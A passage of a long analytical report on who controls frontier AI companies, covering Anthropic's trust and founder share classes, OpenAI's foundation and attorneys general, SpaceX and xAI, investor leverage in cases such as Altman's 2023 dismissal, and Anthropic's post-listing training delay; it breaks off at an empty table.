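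Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders voted 70% to 30% for a proposal, for example, the Class F votes would split the same way and the proposal would pass by that margin. This would give outside shareholders real power, since they hold about four-fifths of Class A. But the seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. A tie would be more likely if a founder left, because the remaining six could split evenly.

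### What the trust can and can't do

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three seats, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A board majority can replace the chief executive, reject a buyer or refuse to fund a project. Shareholders don't normally vote on those decisions, so the founders' 50.1% doesn't let them overrule the board directly.

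The trustees can't give orders to the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company and choose directors they trust, but directors owe their duties to the company, so even a director the trust elected may disagree with the trustees. To stop the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would have to either persuade the directors to act or replace them, and the model might be released before they succeeded.

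It's also unclear whether such a decision would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

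Four of the trust's five seats were filled at the time of the October filing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds, though they can still appoint directors who specialize in AI safety.

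Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so shareholders can't replace them in the ordinary way. This protects the trustees from investors but makes them hard to hold to account. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Vacancies can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trustees could have restored their directors' four-to-three majority at any time by filling the seat.

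### How founders and employees could override the trust

By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, founders and employees can overrule the trust only if they act together. The Class F share lets the founders decide the general shareholder vote, while Class E gives employees a separate vote on certain matters.

From the start, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed when it described the trust in 2023. In the charter, loops found no way to do this, because converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell before the listing how large a supermajority was needed.

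The employee vote probably constrains founders who want to abandon a safety commitment that staff care about. Many of Anthropic's employees could find other well-paid work, and some joined because of the company's stated purpose. But employees also hold valuable shares and options, so they would lose money along with the founders if the trust's directors delayed a profitable model. Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The trust is therefore weakest when founders and staff both oppose the trustees.

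There is still a good argument for letting Anthropic's shareholders override its trust. Fortune compares OpenAI's old nonprofit board with the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that Ben & Jerry's directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it harmed Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. Seven US states sold a total of almost $1 billion in Unilever holdings from their pension funds. A trust that nobody could overrule might make equally costly mistakes, and Anthropic's shareholders couldn't correct them.

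### What would end the arrangement

If fewer than three co-founders remain in Founder LLC and the Class F share disappears, ordinary shareholders would elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. But the board would also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. A hostile buyer who won every contested seat would have to wait for later elections to gain more, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

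The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. "Run" is a little strong because the trust has no authority over strategy, but no other group would have comparable power. If the share ended, or passed to someone whose aims differed from the company's, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public purpose.

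*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) considers how the government might take control of Anthropic. If a government seized a controlling 51% of a hypothetical company with 100 million shares worth $2 each, it would owe the owners about $102 million. At Anthropic, the government could try to take only the Class F and Class T shares, which together elect the whole board. Because those shares have no claim on the company's value, the government might argue that it owed very little.

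This is a speculative legal theory, and Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and courts to be sceptical. A court would probably also decide that control of Anthropic is worth something even without a right to its profits. The government could also lose much of what it wanted if the engineers left.

### Who can enforce the public purpose

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its board more freedom to refuse a buyer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains the difference using Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk would run the site unfairly, Gadinis says, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh concerns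 like that against the price.

Delaware law protects directors who balance different interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a sensible person could approve. A board could therefore probably defend either delaying a model for safety or releasing it to keep up with a competitor. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

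Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances these interests, which excludes people who might be harmed by Anthropic's models but own no shares. In a private company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Once a company lists, $2 million of shares is enough. At the price on the morning of 4 December, that was about 17,500 Anthropic shares. The listing therefore allowed many more investors to sue, although few small investors own that much.

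Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust controls most board seats. This exempts it from some requirements, including having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee.

### SpaceX and the limits on lawsuits

Control of SpaceX is much simpler because Musk reportedly holds 82.4% of the votes, enough to elect and remove directors whatever other shareholders want. In 2024 SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas, which requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger or charter change unless a company sets a lower threshold, so Musk can supply the required votes alone.

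Founders usually get such majorities from shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction *a* of the shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote, the founder's part of the votes is

10*a* ÷ (1 + 9*a*).

A founder with just over 9% of the shares has half the votes. On the same terms, Musk would need 32% of the shares to hold his reported 82.4% of the votes.

Shareholders who can't outvote a controller can sometimes sue, but SpaceX reportedly restricts that too. Since May 2025, Texas has allowed a listed company to require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on the company's behalf. They might bring such a suit if the company overpaid for a business its controller owned. At SpaceX's listing valuation, 3% was worth about $53 billion. Small investors bought about $15 billion of shares in the offering, so even together they would have fallen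 far short of the maximum threshold.

Investors can also sue for their own losses, for example over a false statement in a prospectus, and the 3% rule doesn't cover those cases. But in September 2025 the SEC stopped treating mandatory arbitration as an obstacle to a listing. A company can now require investors to take such claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court, if its home state's law allows it. Arbitration clauses usually prevent investors from suing as a group. An investor who lost $5,000 would then have to pay for her own case, which might cost more than she could win.

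No trust or foundation has the power to stop SpaceX from changing its purpose. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's, but had dropped that status by May 2024. The public learned of the change more than a year later. This suggests that a stated public purpose gives little protection when whoever controls the company can remove it and has no duty to announce the change.

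### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company, although it held only 26% of the shares after the October 2025 recapitalisation. This power doesn't depend on the size of its stake, so new funding rounds don't dilute it. The foundation's board chooses its own members, as the trustees do at Anthropic.

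State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave those of California and Delaware influence over OpenAI's recapitalisation. California's attorney general signed a memorandum with OpenAI that confirms the foundation's power over directors. Delaware's attorney general required the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

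The memorandum gives the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, though, OpenAI's chief executive or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. Anthropic's trustees have no such direct power to halt a release.

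Many of the foundation directors who would have to use these powers also sit on the commercial company's board, so they are partly supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, considers the final terms stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

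OpenAI has slightly reduced the overlap between its foundation's board and its commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Delaware's conditions called for the foundation to have, within a year of the recapitalisation, at least two directors who didn't also sit on the commercial board.

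No outside shareholder can force a sale of OpenAI while the foundation appoints the directors. The foundation could agree to a sale, but the attorneys general might then go to court to protect the foundation's charitable purpose. Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor. But the attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and they depend heavily on OpenAI for information about what happens inside the company.

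### The formal rights of strategic investors

Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic. Court documents from 2025 showed that Google also had no board seat or observer and could own no more than 15% of the company, slightly more than it held after the offering. These limits keep the two cloud companies from electing directors who might favour their chips or data centres, but they don't reduce the influence that comes from supplying Anthropic's computing power.

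Microsoft's main rights in OpenAI have always come from contracts. It had no power to appoint directors even with about 27% of the company. After the 2023 crisis, it held a non-voting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board until it gave the seat up in July 2024.

The contracts have become less restrictive over time.

| Subject | October 2025 agreement | After the April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
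| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032 | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Sales through other cloud companies | Limited for some products until an expert panel confirmed artificial general intelligence | Allowed for all products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel's confirmation | Until 2030, up to a total limit |

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under the older agreement, several of Microsoft's rights would have ended if a panel had judged that OpenAI had achieved this, so both companies had a financial stake in a question that experts dispute. The revision removed most of that uncertainty by setting dates instead.

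Microsoft's licence still gives it some power over OpenAI's technology. The foundation could stop OpenAI from releasing a new model, but Microsoft can keep selling products based on the models it has already licensed, whatever OpenAI's board later decides about OpenAI's own products. A strategic investor's position therefore depends on more than its voting rights.

### How founder control works at Meta and Alphabet

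Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes, according to Porcaro. A 13% stake would carry 60% of the votes if its shares had ten votes each and all others had one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ten-vote shares for its founders and other insiders, one-vote shares for the public and a third class with no votes.

| | Part of the company owned | General votes | Board seats those votes decide | What reduces control |
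|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg at Meta | About 13% | 61% | All | Selling ten-vote shares |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet | Roughly a tenth | Just over half | All | Selling ten-vote shares |
| Seven co-founders at Anthropic | 12.6% | About 60% | Three of seven | Founders leaving Founder LLC |

By these measures, Anthropic's founders have less power than Zuckerberg, because they have to agree among themselves and the trust chooses most of the board. But as they give shares away, they will keep control longer than he would.

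If Anthropic had given its founders ordinary ten-vote shares instead of Class F, their 19% of the voting stock would give them about 70% of the votes today. If they gave away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, and the recipients got one vote per share, the founders would be left with about 29% of the votes. With the Class F share, they would still have 52%.

The design lets charitable founders give without losing control, which removes a reason to delay their gifts. But it also creates a much wider gap between votes and ownership, since the founders would own only about 2.5% of Anthropic after the gifts. Zuckerberg can't reduce his stake nearly as far without losing his voting majority.

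### Which terms came from investors

Private investors had some control rights at Anthropic, but most ended when the company listed. Before that, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, and ordinary shareholders elected two, according to loops. If the company issued certain kinds of new stock without the approval of the preferred shareholders' director, existing investors got protection against dilution. An older version of the charter also required either that director or 61% of the board, meaning five of the seven directors, to approve certain decisions listed in a private agreement.

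The founders' votes now decide all three board seats that the trust does not control. Investors who had put billions of dollars into Anthropic therefore lost their reserved seat just as the public became able to buy shares. Those investors can now sell their shares on the public market, and any who plan to do so within a year have less reason to fight for a board seat.

In 2026, Anthropic was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time, to help shield them from shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* later reported that the company had asked shareholders to approve the founders' extra votes. Existing investors could in principle have refused, since a charter change needs a shareholder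 vote. Their consent is hard to reconcile with Aghion and Bolton's prediction that investors gain control when a company needs a great deal of money. But by the summer of 2026, so many investors wanted Anthropic shares that the company probably had the stronger bargaining position.

The trust is older, and the company itself created it. Anthropic says it created the Class T shares through a charter change when it closed its Series C round in 2023. At first the trust could elect only some of the directors, and the number was to rise gradually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Investors could therefore see, as the company kept raising money, that they would eventually lose the power to choose most of the board. The listing left the trust's majority in place but gave the founders a stronger position alongside it.

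The listing changed voting control less at SpaceX. Musk already held almost four-fifths of the votes while the company was private, with a little over two-fifths of the shares. The listing did change the kind of shareholder he could outvote, from large investors who had negotiated their own terms to members of the public who had to accept the company's terms.

If OpenAI went public, the foundation would not automatically lose its right to appoint directors. But the company would have to publish its charter and most important contracts, probably including its current agreement with Microsoft. For now, Aprill says, "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public.

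## Cases that test how much influence investors have

OpenAI's directors had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but they reinstated him within five days. Investors with few votes can still withhold money, offer jobs to a company's staff or go to court.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no right to replace these directors, and OpenAI had told investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, by far the largest investor, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

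Two of the four directors later explained their reasons under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of pitting executives against each other. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Both accounts concern Altman's conduct rather than a dispute with investors. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's next board also attributed it to a loss of trust, and ruled out worries about product safety or finances.

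Investors wanted Altman back. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, about three times what it had been earlier that year, and the deal was in doubt without him. Some venture investors reportedly considered suing the board, but their case was weak because they had accepted terms that put the nonprofit's mission first.

Microsoft had more leverage. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them and saying that Microsoft had promised them jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its existing models. If the directors had held out, OpenAI might have lost almost all its employees.

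Altman returned with a new board that kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him. The share sale went ahead at a valuation of $86 billion. Microsoft restored the chief executive it wanted but gained only a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which did not give it formal control.

The employees had the most leverage, because Microsoft would have gained only a few executives from its offer if the staff had stayed. But the offer made it much easier for hundreds of people to threaten to leave together. Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, since an engineer whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could expect about $3 million for them in the sale. Loyalty may have mattered as much, and the board never gave staff a detailed explanation. Sutskever himself signed the letter and later said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

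Altman, the staff and the investors all wanted the same result, and they defeated a board that had legal authority but little support inside the company. The episode is therefore hard to call a victory for investors over a founder.

### The bargaining over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors originally held rights to a capped share of its profits. They wanted ordinary shares with no cap, which would also be easier to list on a stock exchange, and they made some of their funding conditional on the change. Investors in the October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

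SoftBank set a firmer deadline in March 2025. The round it led was worth up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at risk was more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025 the company dropped that part, saying it had decided after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank had already set its condition, and it remained an investor. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, with the foundation still choosing the board, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December.

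SoftBank apparently cared much more about owning uncapped shares than about who chose the directors. The investors and the attorneys general could both get most of what they wanted, so the case doesn't show which side would have won a direct conflict.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, because the restructuring changed rights that Microsoft already held. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, a longer licence and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Both sides made large concessions, and Microsoft won its terms through its existing contracts, not by threatening to withhold new money.

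OpenAI's managers wanted the restructuring too, since it would help them raise money. SoftBank's condition may therefore have affected when they restructured more than whether they wanted to. It may also have helped the managers, who could tell regulators that a delay would cost the company $20 billion.

OpenAI sometimes had enough bargaining power to set conditions for its investors. *Highlights musk v altman openai*, an unofficial copy of trial exhibits, includes messages in which Brockman and a colleague discuss asking new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. In October 2024 OpenAI reportedly made a similar request of investors in its funding round.

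In February 2025 Musk led a $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI, which the board rejected. Eight months later the foundation's stake was worth $130 billion. The offer may have helped the foundation by making it harder to accept a low price for its stake, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI's valuation had risen from $157 billion to $500 billion.

He also sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had donated about $38 million. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring but allowed a trial, which took place in spring 2026. The lawsuit did not undo the restructuring. Musk was a former donor and the owner of a competitor, not a shareholder, so the outcome is weak evidence of how a court would treat an investor's claim. But the trial made executives' messages and sworn testimony public, while investors with confidential information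 had no reason to disclose it.

### xAI's mergers

Musk faced much less resistance at his own companies. xAI had dropped its legal status as a benefit corporation by May 2024, the month it raised $6 billion. The new investors may have asked for the change, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. Musk may have wanted fewer obligations.

In March 2025 xAI merged with X, the social network Musk had bought for $44 billion in 2022. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt, so X's owners received 29% of the combined company. One xAI investor told reporters that Musk had not asked investors to approve the merger.

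The prices mattered to anyone who owned only one of the companies. If X was really worth $15 billion, the combined company would be worth $95 billion, and X's owners would hold 29% of it, or about $28 billion. They would gain $13 billion at the expense of xAI's owners. Fidelity's funds had once valued their X shares more than 70% below the purchase price, so a low true value was possible, though X's business had recovered somewhat by 2025. Several large investors owned shares in both companies, so they had less reason to object.

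SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 gave xAI's investors a good price and a path to the stock market. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, about 9% above its reported valuation in a funding round a month earlier. SpaceX's shareholders had more reason to worry, because xAI was reportedly losing about $1 billion a month in 2025. Most of them had little choice but to accept a company in which xAI's former owners held a fifth of the shares, because Musk controlled the vote.

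A November 2025 vote at Tesla allows a rare comparison with shareholders in a public company. A non-binding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI received about 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43% support. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI anyway two months later.

Musk got the investment he wanted with far less than half of Tesla's votes. However, more votes were cast for the proposal than against it, and Tesla's directors may have thought the investment was good for the company. Shareholders who disagreed could sell their Tesla shares within seconds, while a dissatisfied xAI investor might have had to wait months for a buyer that the company would accept.

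### Why Anthropic accepted Gulf money

Anthropic's founders changed their policy because the company needed capital, before any investor is known to have demanded anything. In 2024, when the FTX bankruptcy estate was selling its shares in Anthropic, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, but a fund connected to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares. In July 2025, Wired published an internal message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would itself seek investment from the Gulf states.

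Amodei gave mainly practical reasons. He estimated that more than $100 billion was available in the region, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He admitted that the investments would probably enrich authoritarian leaders, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Amodei also described how a financial investor could gain influence without votes. If a company hopes a fund will invest again, its managers may avoid offending the fund's owners. He wanted to limit this influence by accepting only narrow financial investments. He was more worried about building large data centres in the Gulf, because a government could take control of the computers.

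Qatar's investment authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in 2026. The investors in the September round together bought only about 7% of the company, so Qatar's votes can't have mattered much. No Gulf fund is known to have received a board seat.

Competitors' funding may explain Anthropic's decision to accept Gulf money better than any request from the Gulf. OpenAI and xAI were already raising money there, and the Trump administration was encouraging AI deals with the region. Anthropic could have refused the money if it had been willing to grow more slowly. It is harder to tell whether the money later affected what Anthropic said about Gulf governments, since a company that holds back criticism leaves little evidence of doing so.

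The listing probably reduced this kind of influence, because a company that can sell new shares to the public depends less on any one fund's next investment.

### Altman's reasons for delaying a listing

In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would not list that year. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation. Altman told Fortune that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger of AI.

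That week's concern about safety can't have been the original reason for the delay. OpenAI was already considering a 2027 listing in June, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Dina relays reports that Altman had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for $1 trillion.

SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in a day when the June reports appeared. The company expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shareholders had expected OpenAI to list soon, which would have made the stake easier to value and sell. But they had no obvious way to force a listing, because OpenAI could keep raising private money.

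Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure to list. He had good reason to say this during negotiations with investors, because a company that seems desperate gets a lower price. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether it is easier to talk about a catastrophic future than about present problems.

Valuation is a better explanation for the delay than weak sales. OpenAI spent the autumn asking for a higher valuation than private investors would accept. Its sales had been growing, and Estrada reports that annualised revenue rose 20% from June to July and revenue from businesses rose 32%.

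Anthropic's decision to list in November also makes the safety explanation less convincing, because Anthropic faced the same public alarm and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic itself. Altman may still have believed that OpenAI would handle safety better without the distraction of a listing. Concern about safety and a wish for a higher price would both have led him to wait, so we can't tell from the delay which mattered more.

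### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the industry needs to slow down but should not stop developing AI.

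Anthropic would use the delay to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that it could last longer if the work went badly. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that some launches had slipped as a result and that more than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work.

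Critics had expected the listing to make such decisions harder. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reported their view that the listing would test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asked whether the authority to pause a release would last if the company missed a revenue target.

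The shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed 15.86% higher, while the Nasdaq Composite index gained 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The company's value rose by about $195 billion that day, about $177 billion more than if it had risen in line with the index.

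The shares were already recovering, so the full $177 billion should not be read as approval of the delay. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported on 24 November that the shares had fallen below the offer price. BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price* reported that they rose about 11% on 27 November, during a wider market rally. More than half of the recovery from the previous week's low to the 30 November close came before the announcement.

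Investors had also heard rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, according to Nolan. The rumours had some basis, since Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. Some investors may have bought the shares on 30 November because they thought Anthropic's unreleased models were more capable than they had realised. News about cryptography continued to affect trading that week, and the shares reached a new high of $123.18 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

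The direct cost of the delay was probably too small to noticeably affect the share price. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion of revenue in six weeks. Even if the delay eventually cost it a tenth of that, the loss would be less than 0.1% of its market value. The price could still rise on any good news even if investors disliked the delay.

Stein's model of short-term pressure predicts cuts to spending that investors can't see, but Amodei announced and explained the delay. The founders also have less reason than most managers to worry about the share price over the next few months, because they sold only about 1.4% of their shares in the offering and the lock-up covers the rest. Employees have a stronger interest in the short-term price because they could sell some of their shares on the first day.

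### How little the delay may change

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models during the delay.

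Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This delay could matter more because it repeats with each generation.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, used throughout the period of rapid AI progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
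| 14-day wait, in a separate estimate | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait, in the same separate estimate | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The separate estimates come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sets of figures rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the model is wrong about how quickly AI can speed up its own development, both sets will be wrong.

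Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer, but the announced measures fall far short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly small. Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can be substantial commercially even if the forecasters are right about capabilities, since a competitor with a better model could win customers in six weeks. But a delay that barely affects AI's progress may also require little sacrifice from shareholders. Their reaction to a six-month pause during a quarter of falling sales would be much better evidence of their influence.

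### Comparing Anthropic before and after the listing

Anthropic had made similar decisions while private. In spring 2026 it declined to release its Mythos model publicly, saying the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company's valuation still more than doubled between February and May. Revenue growth can explain that rise, but withholding the model didn't drive investors away.

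Days after submitting its draft prospectus in June, Anthropic called for a pause in AI development. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as a business strategy to turn regulators' attention to frontier AI while Anthropic kept racing ahead. Amodei's September essay, also published before the listing, called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom.

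The November delay therefore continued a policy that Anthropic had adopted under private owners. Its managers may have decided on the delay before the listing, since they had planned to start the training run in November. In his essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The claim is plausible, but a chief executive has an interest in making it, and outsiders can rarely check how much a company lost by being cautious.

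Public criticism and the risk of losing staff may have influenced the delay more than shareholders did. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company that uses its safety record to recruit staff needs to take such criticism seriously even if its shareholders don't care.

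### Whether private investors push harder

| Case | What investors wanted | Their main lever | What happened | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Altman's return | Microsoft's job offers | Altman returned | Staff loyalty and the employees' own shares |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Uncapped shares | Money that depended on the change | They got the shares, but not control | Managers wanted the same change |
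| xAI's mergers | A good price and a way to sell | Refusing to fund Musk again | Musk's plans went ahead | Many investors approved |
| Gulf money at Anthropic | A share of the gains | Money for later rounds | Anthropic changed its policy | Competitors were raising money there |
| OpenAI's delayed listing | For some, an earlier chance to sell | Little while private money lasted | OpenAI waited | Concern about safety or price |
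| Anthropic's training delay | Probably high returns | Selling their shares | The price rose | Cryptography news and a market recovery |

Private investors seem to put more pressure on a company than public ones do when it needs their next payment. SoftBank could put $20 billion of funding at risk with one contract term. When a public shareholder sells, the company keeps the money it has already raised. But a lower share price makes future fundraising and employee pay more expensive, which gives public investors some influence over a company that still needs a lot of capital.

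Founder control probably matters more in an open dispute. Musk completed his mergers on his own terms, and OpenAI's most powerful investors succeeded in 2023 only with help from Altman and his staff. No case shows investors forcing a founder with secure voting control to abandon something he clearly wanted. But most of these founders had plenty of willing investors, so their success may owe as much to the investment boom as to their votes.

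Comparing private and public investors gives too little attention to employees, who often own shares and can stop work. Money alone can't replace their labour quickly. They defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and at Anthropic they may have pushed managers towards caution. Their influence can favour either faster commercial growth or more safety, depending on what they believe and how much of their wealth is at stake.

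The effect of a listing can't be separated from the effect of founder control in these cases. SpaceX and Anthropic are listed and their founders control most shareholder votes, while OpenAI is private and its founders lack that control. Comparing Anthropic before and after its listing doesn't solve this, because its founders gained their extra votes at the same time.

Investors can also influence a company without any visible dispute, because founders may drop a plan if they expect investors to object. The clearest test of investor influence would be a long, expensive safety delay at a listed company whose founders could lose a shareholder vote. None of the three companies has yet faced this test.

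## What the prospectuses revealed that the public had not been told

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the public knew the company's approximate revenue, mostly from leaks. The public knew much less about its spending commitments, and didn't know that some of the company's revenue came from customers who broke its rules.

### Anthropic's figures before and after the filing

In June 2026, Smalera collected the public record, including leaked investor materials, and PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) added an analyst's estimates. In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the compute commitments Anthropic had announced at more than $180 billion. The table compares these sources and later leaks with the October prospectus and its November amendment.

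| Item | Known or estimated before | Filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
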